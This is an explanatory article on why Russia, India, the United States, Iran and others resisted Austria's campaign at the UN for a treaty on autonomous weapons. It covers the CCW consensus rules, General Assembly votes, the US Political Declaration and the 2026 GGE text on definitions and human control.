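# Opposition to Austria's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

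## What Austria wants and how UN weapons talks work

Once activated, an autonomous weapons system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no treaty deals specifically with them yet. Austria leads a group of states that wants one. Russia, India, the United States, Israel and Iran have each resisted that campaign in some way, and a group of mostly Western states accepts talks in Geneva but not in New York. Much of the dispute is about procedure, including the rules of the two forums.

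### The weapons and the rules Austria proposes

A drone sent to look for tanks along a front line might stream video to a soldier, who picks the target. Alternatively, software on board might compare sensor data with a stored profile of a tank and make the drone dive as soon as it finds a match. The second drone is an autonomous weapons system, because its crew chose a kind of target and an area but nobody chose the particular tank it attacks.

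In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria described autonomous weapons as systems that select targets and apply force without further human intervention after activation. UN texts usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but Austria would drop "lethal" because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, protects civilians from injury as well as death. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the provisional wording of the diplomats negotiating in Geneva, keeps the word and covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

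Austria wants a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) sets three conditions for the people who authorise an attack. First, they must understand the system well enough to know what will trigger it, including by mistake, and to trace the result back to a human decision. Second, they must assess the place where they mean to use it. Third, they must limit how long it operates, over what area and how many times it strikes, so that they can foresee the outcome. Under this third condition they must also be able to adjust the system or switch it off if circumstances change. The prohibition would cover any system that cannot meet all three conditions, and any system that targets people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person".

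The treaty could ban the tank-hunting drone or only regulate it, depending on how the drone is built and used. A crew that confines it to armoured vehicles, over a few square kilometres of open country, for half an hour and with a working recall link, would probably satisfy Austria's conditions, and the treaty would regulate the drone without banning it. If the same drone roams over a town for a day, with software that keeps learning after launch, the crew can no longer predict what it will identify as a tank, and the drone would be illegal. A drone that hunts soldiers is a harder case, because Austria's wording does not settle whether any way of targeting people by machine would respect their dignity.

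Other supporters of the two-tier approach describe a narrower first tier that prohibits only weapons nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law. Austria (2025) acknowledged in consultations in New York that such weapons are already unlawful. It argues for a treaty because the existing rules are addressed to human beings and give too little guidance on how to apply them to algorithms. States already disagree about what "control" and "predictability" require, so each could apply the same law differently. States must also review the legality of new weapons before using them, and Austria argued that these reviews are only as good as the rules they apply. I think this is a better argument for new law than a claim that existing law does not cover autonomous weapons at all, which Austria does not make.

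### Geneva and New York

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a Geneva-based treaty with 128 parties. Protocols added to the treaty restrict particular weapons, so far including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The main military powers take part. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all attended the 2018 sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. Iran attended only as an observer because it had not joined the convention.

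A protocol on autonomous weapons would have to clear several stages:

1. The parties give the GGE a mandate, at their yearly meeting or at the review conference they hold every five years.
2. The GGE works out a text and reports back.
3. The parties decide whether to open negotiations on a protocol.
4. The parties adopt what the negotiators produce.
5. Each government chooses whether to join.

Every stage except the last requires consensus, meaning that no state objects. The mandate in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) applied this rule to both the group's work and its report.

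If 127 parties want a protocol and one does not, the protocol is not adopted. The objector could have stayed out of it anyway, since a protocol binds only the states that join. By early 2021, 125 states had joined the convention but only 109 had joined its protocol on blinding lasers, according to *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021). With the veto, the objector can also keep the other 127 from adopting rules for themselves under the CCW.

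The consensus rule arose by accident. According to Rosert, a political scientist in Hamburg, delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The treaty requires parties to adopt later protocols in the same manner as the convention, and they have treated the 1980 adoption as a precedent ever since. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure, and Rosert recommended a two-thirds majority. She also acknowledged that consensus has advantages, since states are more likely to obey rules they have all accepted, and long exposure to the arguments can change opponents' minds.

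The procedure is simpler in New York. A sponsor submits a draft resolution to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The committee votes, then the full Assembly votes, and every UN member, including Iran, may take part. A majority is enough to pass a resolution, but it does not bind states. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, open consultations or put an item on next year's agenda. It can only "call upon" the CCW parties to act, as the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) does.

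Russia's experience in the autumn of 2024 illustrates the difference. When the CCW parties met in Geneva that November, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers' participation, so the parties had to meet informally (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Less than three weeks later in New York, Russia voted against Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, but the resolution passed by 166 votes to 3.

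Objectors still have some influence in New York. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which co-founded the campaign for a treaty, that resolution did not open treaty negotiations because a small number of states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. A sponsor who wants a large majority has reason to leave out provisions that would lose votes.

States can also negotiate a treaty outside both forums. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008 after failing to get consensus in the CCW. Those treaties bind only the states that join them, so an autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could leave out the states with the most advanced systems.

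### The campaign from 2014 to the 2026 target

The CCW talks began as informal meetings of experts. The GGE took over in 2017 with a deliberately broad mandate because governments still disagreed about what the problem was, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. In April 2018, Austria and others proposed that the CCW agree in November to negotiate a binding instrument on fully autonomous weapons. The proposal appears in *Report on Activities* (2018) by Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental groups that seeks a treaty.

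Austria, Brazil and Chile wrote a proposal for the August session, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists as a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument". It asked for a treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons systems, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots. The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. The GGE's report listed the proposal without the word "meaningful". The report also listed three other options: a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures.

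The group agreed on a list of principles, ten in 2018 and eleven in 2019. They affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. Another principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, without calling it the only one. The parties endorsed the list in November 2019 but, as the Arms Control Association reported, could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. The principles create no new obligations. The United States also insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the GGE's 2019 report.

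The Review Conference of December 2021 was the next chance for a decision. The GGE's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, had drafted a report with one track for unacceptable systems and another for systems that need regulation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Russia and a handful of other delegations, particularly India and Cuba, opposed most of it. The chair could issue his draft only as a summary in his own name. The conference then settled for ten more days of talks in 2022, with the group again working by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Not every objection to a text reflects hostility to a treaty, however, since Cuba co-sponsored Austria's draft resolution in New York four years later.

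Austria next took the issue to the First Committee, with a statement rather than a resolution. On 21 October 2022 Alexander Kmentt, then Austria's director for disarmament, spoke for 70 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Their *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* described the two-tier approach as an area of convergence and called for "internationally agreed rules and limits", but not for a treaty. The campaign group Article 36 noted at the time, in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, that the drafters had sought broad appeal and left contentious issues unresolved. Russia, China, India, Israel and Iran did not sign. Neither did Brazil, which had been Austria's partner in 2018 and was chairing the GGE in 2022.

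The 2026 deadline came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross. On 5 October 2023 they jointly urged governments to negotiate a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions and to conclude it by 2026. Guterres repeated the date in his report on governments' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed. Austria endorsed the date. In August 2026, with no treaty near completion, the UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

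By then Austria had been sponsoring resolutions in New York for three years. Kmentt, now its ambassador to the UN in Geneva and earlier one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, gave Austria's reasons to an Asian security forum in April 2026. His remarks appeared in print that August as Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*. He said the GGE concentrates on humanitarian law and so neglects the spread of the weapons to armed groups, the danger of escalation, human rights and criminal law. He also said the resolutions "democratize" the discussion, because many states, especially in Asia, do not belong to the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings, yet cheap autonomous weapons will reach them too.

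Kmentt also said that the resolutions set out clear expectations of the GGE, and that a united call from the wider membership could give impetus to the next phase. So Austria uses the Assembly partly to put pressure on the Geneva talks. It still works through the CCW as well. It was one of the 42 High Contracting Parties (2025) that thanked the GGE's chair for the latest rolling text, and Kmentt hoped that the Review Conference of November 2026 would make that text the basis for negotiations. But a government that relies on the consensus rule to protect its interests has some reason to dislike this pressure, even if the two forums complement each other.

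### Four objections that recur

States' positions on a treaty vary more than their votes show. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh a wider range of considerations than they express in the debate. Four objections recur, and a state can hold any one of them without the others.

Some governments maintain that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so they see the task as applying it, perhaps with shared guidance and better legal reviews. They disagree with Austria about how much the general rules settle when software selects the target.

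A government can favour a treaty and still object to holding talks in the General Assembly. Several states told the Secretary-General that parallel talks there could fragment the work of the GGE, which includes the states with the most advanced capabilities. Austria replies that the Assembly discusses subjects the GGE does not address and includes countries left out of the Geneva talks.

In the GGE's 2019 sessions, Russia and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law, for instance by applying force more precisely. Machines do not tire or panic, and if the two countries are right, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Austria accepts that artificial intelligence could help to protect civilians but doubts that a machine can reliably tell a fighter from someone who is surrendering or wounded, because a person's status depends on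 context and can change in seconds. Whether it can is partly an empirical question, and the answer may well be different for identifying a tank in open country than for judging the status of a man in a street.

Others object that nobody has defined what a treaty would regulate. Russia wanted the GGE to discuss future systems with advanced artificial intelligence, not existing ones. India suggested that the ability to learn or to redefine a mission should be a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Several states also want to exclude missile defences that have fired automatically for decades. Supporters of a treaty answer that negotiators can settle the definition as they write the prohibitions, but a government that operates such defences has an interest in knowing whether a treaty would cover them before it agrees to negotiate.

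## 2023 and 2024: objections to the first resolutions, and the American alternative

Austria's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the weapons and on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report to the General Assembly a year later. The Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies could also contribute. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's 2024 agenda but did not call for treaty negotiations. It urged states to act "in particular through" the GGE, the expert group in Geneva.

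Governments and groups of governments sent in 58 submissions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, campaigners found that 47 states favoured some form of prohibition or regulation in these submissions. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States remained opposed to a treaty or undecided.

The 2024 resolution added two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members and to civil society. Delegates would discuss the UN Secretary-General's report, including matters the GGE had not examined in detail. In deference to the GGE in Geneva, the sponsors specified that the consultations had to be "in full complementarity" with its mandate and, if possible, follow one of its meetings. The resolution noted the Secretary-General's calls for a two-tier treaty but did not endorse them.

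| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the first resolution in committee. In the full Assembly, Niger abstained and the other four voted no again. Yes votes fell from 164 in committee to 152 in the Assembly, mostly because of absences, since only Madagascar and South Sudan switched from yes to abstention.

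When the Assembly voted in 2024 to hold consultations on the UN Secretary-General's report, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. Mali and Niger now voted yes and India abstained. Seven states moved from yes to abstention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Of these, only Poland had explained its vote in 2023, saying that forums other than the GGE often lack technical capacity and neglect the balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. The 2024 resolution opened talks in a forum other than the GGE. The war in Ukraine may also have influenced the six European states, though Poland's statement did not mention it.

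Delegates also voted on individual paragraphs. The one that set up the New York consultations got the fewest yes votes in committee in 2024, 131 to 4 with 20 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). Austria therefore lost more votes over the choice of forum than over anything the text said about the weapons.

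### Russia's case

The verbatim record of 1 November 2023, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023), contains more than a dozen explanations of vote, or statements of a delegation's reasons, on Austria's draft. Russia gave the most hostile one. It called the GGE "the only and best forum", arguing that every state with significant research in the field takes part and that the group weighs humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia said that moving the subject to New York would only divide the discussion.

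In 2024 Russia also said that it saw no "added value" in consultations there. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) describes the GGE as already inclusive, since states outside the CCW and other interested bodies may attend. Later that month in Geneva, however, Russia held up a meeting of the CCW parties by demanding limits on observers.

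Supporters of the resolution did not want to replace the GGE. Brazil, which had chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, voted yes because it thought the GGE might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience". Indonesia welcomed a dialogue that included states outside the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2024) argued that talks in New York could cover ethics, human rights law, criminal law and uses outside armed conflict.

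The first resolution did not undermine the GGE that autumn, despite Russia's warning. On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the committee vote, the CCW parties gave the group up to 20 days of meetings over two years. Its task, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The decision required consensus, and Russia did not block it. This shows that the two tracks could coexist, though the timing does not prove that pressure from New York helped.

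Russia said that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no updating, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. Israel and Türkiye also called existing law sufficient. Austria replies that rules written for human beings leave too much open when software selects the target. Türkiye's statement gives this reply some support, because it holds that weapons without meaningful human control already conflict with humanitarian law, whereas the United States had insisted on taking "human control" out of the GGE's 2019 report as a stand-alone phrase. If governments cannot agree whether the law requires human control, it is hard to say that existing law is sufficient.

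Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. It cited presentations to the GGE on their use in defence, against terrorists and against mines, and complained that Austria's draft dwelt on risks. The complaint was partly fair. The resolution recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians, but its paragraph on the effects of autonomous weapons lists only dangers: an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. South Korea, which voted for the resolution, also asked for more balance.

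Russia's last objection was to the weight the draft gave to ethics and human rights. It saw no reason to treat "the principles of humanity" and the demands of public conscience as the "absolute and sole condition" for banning a weapon. These phrases echo the Martens clause, a passage in treaties on the law of war since 1899 that protects people in cases the treaties do not cover. Austria's text did not make ethics the sole condition, since it listed ethical concerns alongside humanitarian, legal, security and technological ones. Egypt answered more directly that even if an algorithm could determine what is lawful, it could never determine what is ethical, and so it must not have full control over a decision to kill. On Egypt's view, an accurate and lawful strike by a machine could still be wrong, however well the machine was engineered.

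### Iran, China and the missing definition

Iran abstained in both years. In 2023 it complained that the draft did not clearly define "lethal autonomous weapons" or the scope of the term. It also thought human rights did not belong in a First Committee text, and objected to a paragraph praising a conference whose organisers, it said, had deliberately excluded some UN members. It wanted the GGE to concentrate on the CCW's members.

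Iran differed on that last point from Russia, which wanted the whole debate inside the GGE. Iran has not joined the CCW and did not want the group to extend its reach beyond the states that have. But if the GGE is for CCW members only, states such as Iran need another place to discuss the weapons, which is one of Austria's arguments for the General Assembly.

China and Israel, which also abstained, objected that the draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems". China said the two are different concepts. Israel feared that dropping "lethal" would broaden the debate and slow it down. In the views collected by the UN Secretary-General, several states replied that lethality depends on how forces use a weapon, not on its design, and that the word has no basis in humanitarian law. Supporters of a treaty wanted to settle the definition during negotiations,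 but Türkiye, another abstainer, said that a binding text without an agreed definition would not serve its purpose and could be abused.

China abstained but told the committee that it supports a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states agree on what those weapons are. This commits China to very little for now, because that agreement would need its own consent.

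### India moves from no to abstention

Explaining its vote after the 2023 ballot, India said that the CCW was the appropriate forum for balancing military necessity against humanitarian imperatives, and that parallel processes duplicated effort. It wanted the GGE to reach common understandings on definitions first, and said that introducing ideas that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability", would not help.

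India's votes on individual paragraphs show more precisely what it objected to. It abstained on all four operative paragraphs, which set out what the resolution would do, including the request for a report and the agenda item. It cast the only vote against each of two preambular paragraphs, one affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and the other warning of the weapons' impact on global security and regional stability.

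In 2024 India abstained on the resolution as a whole. Its reasons had hardly changed. India (2024) still regarded talks in New York as duplication. It abstained on the paragraphs that set them up and voted against the paragraphs that replaced the two it had opposed before. It added that human rights law and international criminal law fall outside the First Committee's subject matter. Supporters of the resolution want these bodies of law included because police and border forces could use the same weapons in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply.

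The statement does not explain why the same objections now led to a softer vote. The new text deferred to the GGE at greater length, which may have helped, although it also created the talks that India considered unnecessary. The next vote makes accommodation a more likely explanation, because India (2025) voted in favour and acknowledged the co-sponsors' efforts to meet its concerns, while repeating that the CCW is the right forum.

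None of this means India supports a treaty. In another statement on the GGE's work, India said it could support a "politically binding instrument" based on the principles the group agreed in 2019, and it warned against stigmatising the technology. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, describes India as preferring flexible, voluntary commitments.

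### The American yes

The United States voted for both resolutions. In 2023 it said that the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the GGE's work if it was balanced and aimed at progress by consensus. In the same statement it rejected "the creation of a parallel process" and said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and that states first had to clarify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Australia said much the same, and South Korea warned against an "arbitrary deadline".

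Voting yes on these terms gave Washington influence over the text. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames an unnamed "small number of highly-militarised states" for demanding changes that narrowed the second resolution. Human Rights Watch did name the United States as an opponent of a negotiating mandate. Stop Killer Robots concluded that the subject needs a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". But the General Assembly was such a forum in 2024, and the sponsors still made concessions to keep a large majority.

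Pakistan answered the argument that a treaty was premature by saying that states had been discussing the weapons for almost a decade and that the GGE should now work towards a protocol. Brazil described the disagreement more neutrally, saying that states that expect technology to outpace diplomacy want to go straight to a treaty, while states that hope to build the weapons want to know what they can do before accepting limits. Egypt more bluntly blamed the "misguided belief by some States" that they could keep absolute dominance in the field.

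Clarifying the law before writing a treaty is reasonable, but the American statement included no test for when the clarification would be complete, so a government could make the same argument every year.

### The Political Declaration and the draft articles

In February 2023 the United States launched its own alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. A month earlier, the Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The declaration covers all military artificial intelligence, and 58 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Austria itself, but not China, India, Iran or Russia.

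Endorsing states say that they should:

- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure that their use of the technology complies with international law;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons;
- train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and not to trust its output blindly;
- build systems for well-defined uses, with methods and data that their own defence staff can audit;
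- test systems throughout their service life, and check that those which go on learning keep their safety features;
- keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off.

The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or require human control over individual attacks. It has no inspectors or penalties, and each government judges its own compliance. Since January 2025, the US administration responsible for it has been one that later turned against Austria's resolutions. Endorsement creates no legal duty, so the United States could stop following the declaration without formally withdrawing, and the number of endorsers would stay the same.

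The second alternative dealt with autonomous weapons alone. In March 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles to the GGE. The American delegation said the articles were meant to clarify how the principles and rules of humanitarian law apply, and to set out measures to implement them. Australia praised the draft's "granularity".

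The articles spell out how armed forces' existing duties apply to autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians, for example, so the articles rule out autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. It also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive, so they rule out systems that would always cause such harm. They turn the duty to take precautions into practical measures, such as limits on targets, area and duration. A state would therefore give up no weapon it may lawfully use now, but it would have a more detailed account of what the law requires.

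This overlaps with the narrower version of the two-tier approach. According to Japan, the GGE agreed by consensus in 2023 that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and the 2024 resolution repeated the point. The two camps disagree on whether to prohibit anything more and whether to put the rules in a treaty.

### One drone under three sets of rules

Suppose an army wants a small drone that hunts enemy soldiers. Its software recognises people who carry rifles and wear a certain uniform. A commander releases it over a trench line for thirty minutes, within a fixed area, and can recall it at any time, but nobody approves the individual strikes.

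Under the Political Declaration, the army would review the drone's legality, put a senior official in charge of oversight, test the drone, train the crews and keep the recall link working. It could then deploy the drone. If the tests went badly, the declaration would give the army good reason to wait, but other states would have no right to see the results.

Under the draft articles, whether the drone is permitted depends on whether it can be used within humanitarian law. That law forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded, even though he still wears the uniform and may have a rifle nearby. The articles, like existing law, would permit the drone if it can recognise such soldiers, or if the commander can manage the risk in another way, such as by keeping it away from places where they are likely to be. Otherwise, the commander could not use it.

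Under Austria's two-tier proposal, the time limit, the fixed area and the recall link count in the drone's favour, but the clause on human dignity leaves open whether it would be legal. According to Human Rights Watch, most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit all autonomous systems that target people, which would make the drone illegal however well it performed.

If the drone's software keeps learning after launch, the declaration calls for the army to monitor the drone's safety features, while Austria's foreseeability test could make the drone illegal.

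### Voluntary norms or a treaty

Part of the case for voluntary norms is that states can adopt them faster than a treaty. The declaration gathered 58 endorsements in less than two years, while ten years of talks in Geneva had produced no treaty. Defence ministries can also begin work on testing, training and legal review immediately, before states agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Türkiye similarly wanted the GGE to prioritise a code of conduct and confidence-building measures, to create better conditions for later agreement.

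The other part of the argument is that a treaty negotiated without the main military powers could leave their weapons untouched, whereas the United States wrote the declaration and its allies joined it. This argument is weaker than it looks. Voluntary rules may be easier to accept, but China, India and Russia, which are also the states Austria finds hardest to persuade, stayed out of the declaration even though it would not have bound them.

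Campaigners object mainly to omissions in the American texts. Human Rights Watch wants "explicit new international rules" against removing human control, but neither text prohibits weapons for lacking it. Egypt was concerned that guidelines might replace a ban, and asked that any such initiative state expressly that it does not prejudice efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

The declaration is also in some tension with Washington's own objection to parallel processes. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reports concern among governments that running several processes at once could fragment the debate and make consensus harder. The United States could answer that its declaration covers military artificial intelligence in general and leaves the negotiation of weapons rules to the GGE. Austria could make a similar argument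 about its resolutions, which asked for a report and two days of talks and left any decision on a protocol to the CCW parties.

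## 2024 to September 2026: disputes over defining and banning the weapons

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE drafted elements of an instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial drafts between November 2024 and September 2025. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the last session, the chair stopped the clock so delegates could work past the deadline. They adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, with no objection from Russia or the United States.

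### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. In the final week, delegates kept the core of this definition and argued over the qualifiers. By the last afternoon, their wording covered a system that "is capable of" doing these things. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the chair stated for the record that a system's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them. Ireland had called one such proposal a loophole. A manufacturer could have used it to keep a weapon outside the text by describing the autonomous mode as a backup.

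The word "lethal" stayed in the name because the GGE's mandate uses it. A sub-paragraph removes most of the word's effect, since a system still counts if it is used only to injure people or destroy objects. South Korea wanted to add "with lethal force" to the main sentence. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August, Panama objected for the same reason Austria gives for dropping "lethal", and New Zealand feared that the addition would narrow the scope too far.

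"Select and engage" caused more difficulty, because people nearly always choose something before launching a weapon. The text covers a system if personnel set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack, but not if personnel have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. Germany understood this exclusion to apply to fire-and-forget weapons, which home in on a target that someone has already chosen. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every member of the group. The chair kept his word order, but his recorded explanation limits the exclusion to groups that personnel have picked out.

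Brazil, Ireland and Pakistan also saw a gap in the exclusion. Ireland was concerned about the time between identifying a target and striking it, which the chair's explanation does not limit. A commander who identifies six vehicles at noon knows much less about them by three o'clock, and a drone still circling overhead might then hit something that nobody has assessed.

### Control, judgment and the missing "meaningful"

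Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" helps dialogue, because people who disagree about what autonomy is can still agree that humans should keep control. The Pentagon's directive requires human "judgment" instead. The difference matters in practice because a commander can finish exercising judgment at launch, whereas control suggests some influence over the weapon afterwards.

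The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". On the opening morning of the final session, the United Kingdom asked for "control and human judgment" instead (United Nations, 2026, transcript). It argued that only humans exercise judgment, while states put measures of control in place over their systems. The adopted report affirms that compliance with the law requires both judgment and control.

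Governments still disagree about how much control that is. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that the two terms create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control. The following week, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations transcript. The December draft had listed fairly concrete measures: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon, and no significant change to its mission parameters without human involvement. Accepting those measures would commit a government to little if it could still choose its own methods of control.

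### What the drafts lost

Shortly before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) assessed the July 2026 draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but noted that it no longer included a restriction from earlier versions. The restriction would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

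On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have, so he left the matter to future negotiations (United Nations, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

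More of the text was removed in the last two days. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law in general. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

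The text kept the two-tier structure only in its narrow version, prohibiting weapons and uses that humanitarian law already forbids, with no ban on systems that target people. This is close to the draft articles that the United States and six other countries submitted in 2023. In remarks published before the final session in a symposium on the law blog Opinio Juris, Kmentt had called the draft a translation of humanitarian law's principles, "which were written for humans", into autonomous warfare. A state that opposes new law can accept a text that translates existing principles. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

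Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The states had endorsed earlier versions of the text, before the final cuts, but Austria still wanted negotiations on what remained.

### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

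Many navies mount the Phalanx gun on their ships to defend against incoming missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, it uses radar to search for objects, evaluates and tracks them, and fires. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. One model might carry a stored profile of mobile radars and attack any radar that matches, while a simpler model might only be able to fly to vehicles that its crew has marked on a screen.

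The US Defense Department's directive covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) notes, so a weapon would still be covered if a computer approved its shots. A narrow definition would require full independence. India's suggestion is close to this, since it says a system should be able to learn or redefine its mission to count as autonomous.

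| Weapon | Agreed text, 2026 | US Defense Department | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun with an automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Munition that hunts for a type of radar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Munition that can only attack marked vehicles | No | No | No |

The gun falls under the agreed text because its crew sets a category, roughly "fast objects coming towards us", and the software picks the object. Because the text applies to what a weapon can do, the gun seems to stay within it even when a sailor approves every shot. The gun is also not excluded by the fact that it mostly shoots at missiles. The radar-hunting munition qualifies for the same reasons. The simpler model falls outside the text because the crew has chosen the specific group of vehicles.

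A munition that offers both modes is harder to classify, because the exclusion depends on what the crew did before a particular attack, while the rest of the definition depends on what the weapon can do. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the text covers such a munition in either mode, but a government could argue otherwise.

Under the narrow definition, none of these weapons is autonomous. The gun cannot change its mission, and people chose the munition's profile and search area. A treaty using this definition would barely affect weapons now in service. A total ban using either broader definition would outlaw the gun. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Leiden dissertation chapter, gives the gun as an example of autonomous weapons that have arguably existed for decades. Austria's two-tier approach mostly avoids this dilemma, because a weapon can meet its definition and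 still be legal under certain conditions.

### Whether existing law is enough

Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" in 2012 and was still arguing for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2016. *Out of the Loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, defended existing law in response to the 2012 report. The rule against indiscriminate attacks allows the use in open sea of an autonomous weapon that can tell a warship from a ferry, and prohibits the use of one that cannot. On this view, a ban would only take away lawful weapons, because the others are already prohibited.

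This is a strong objection to a total ban. It also has some force against the two-tier approach, because the prohibitions in the agreed text mostly repeat existing law. But it assumes existing law is the same for every state. Türkiye pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting and reviewing new weapons. It accepted each "must" in the report only as far as its own obligations went, and denied that the wording reflects settled customary law. The same text could therefore impose different duties on different states.

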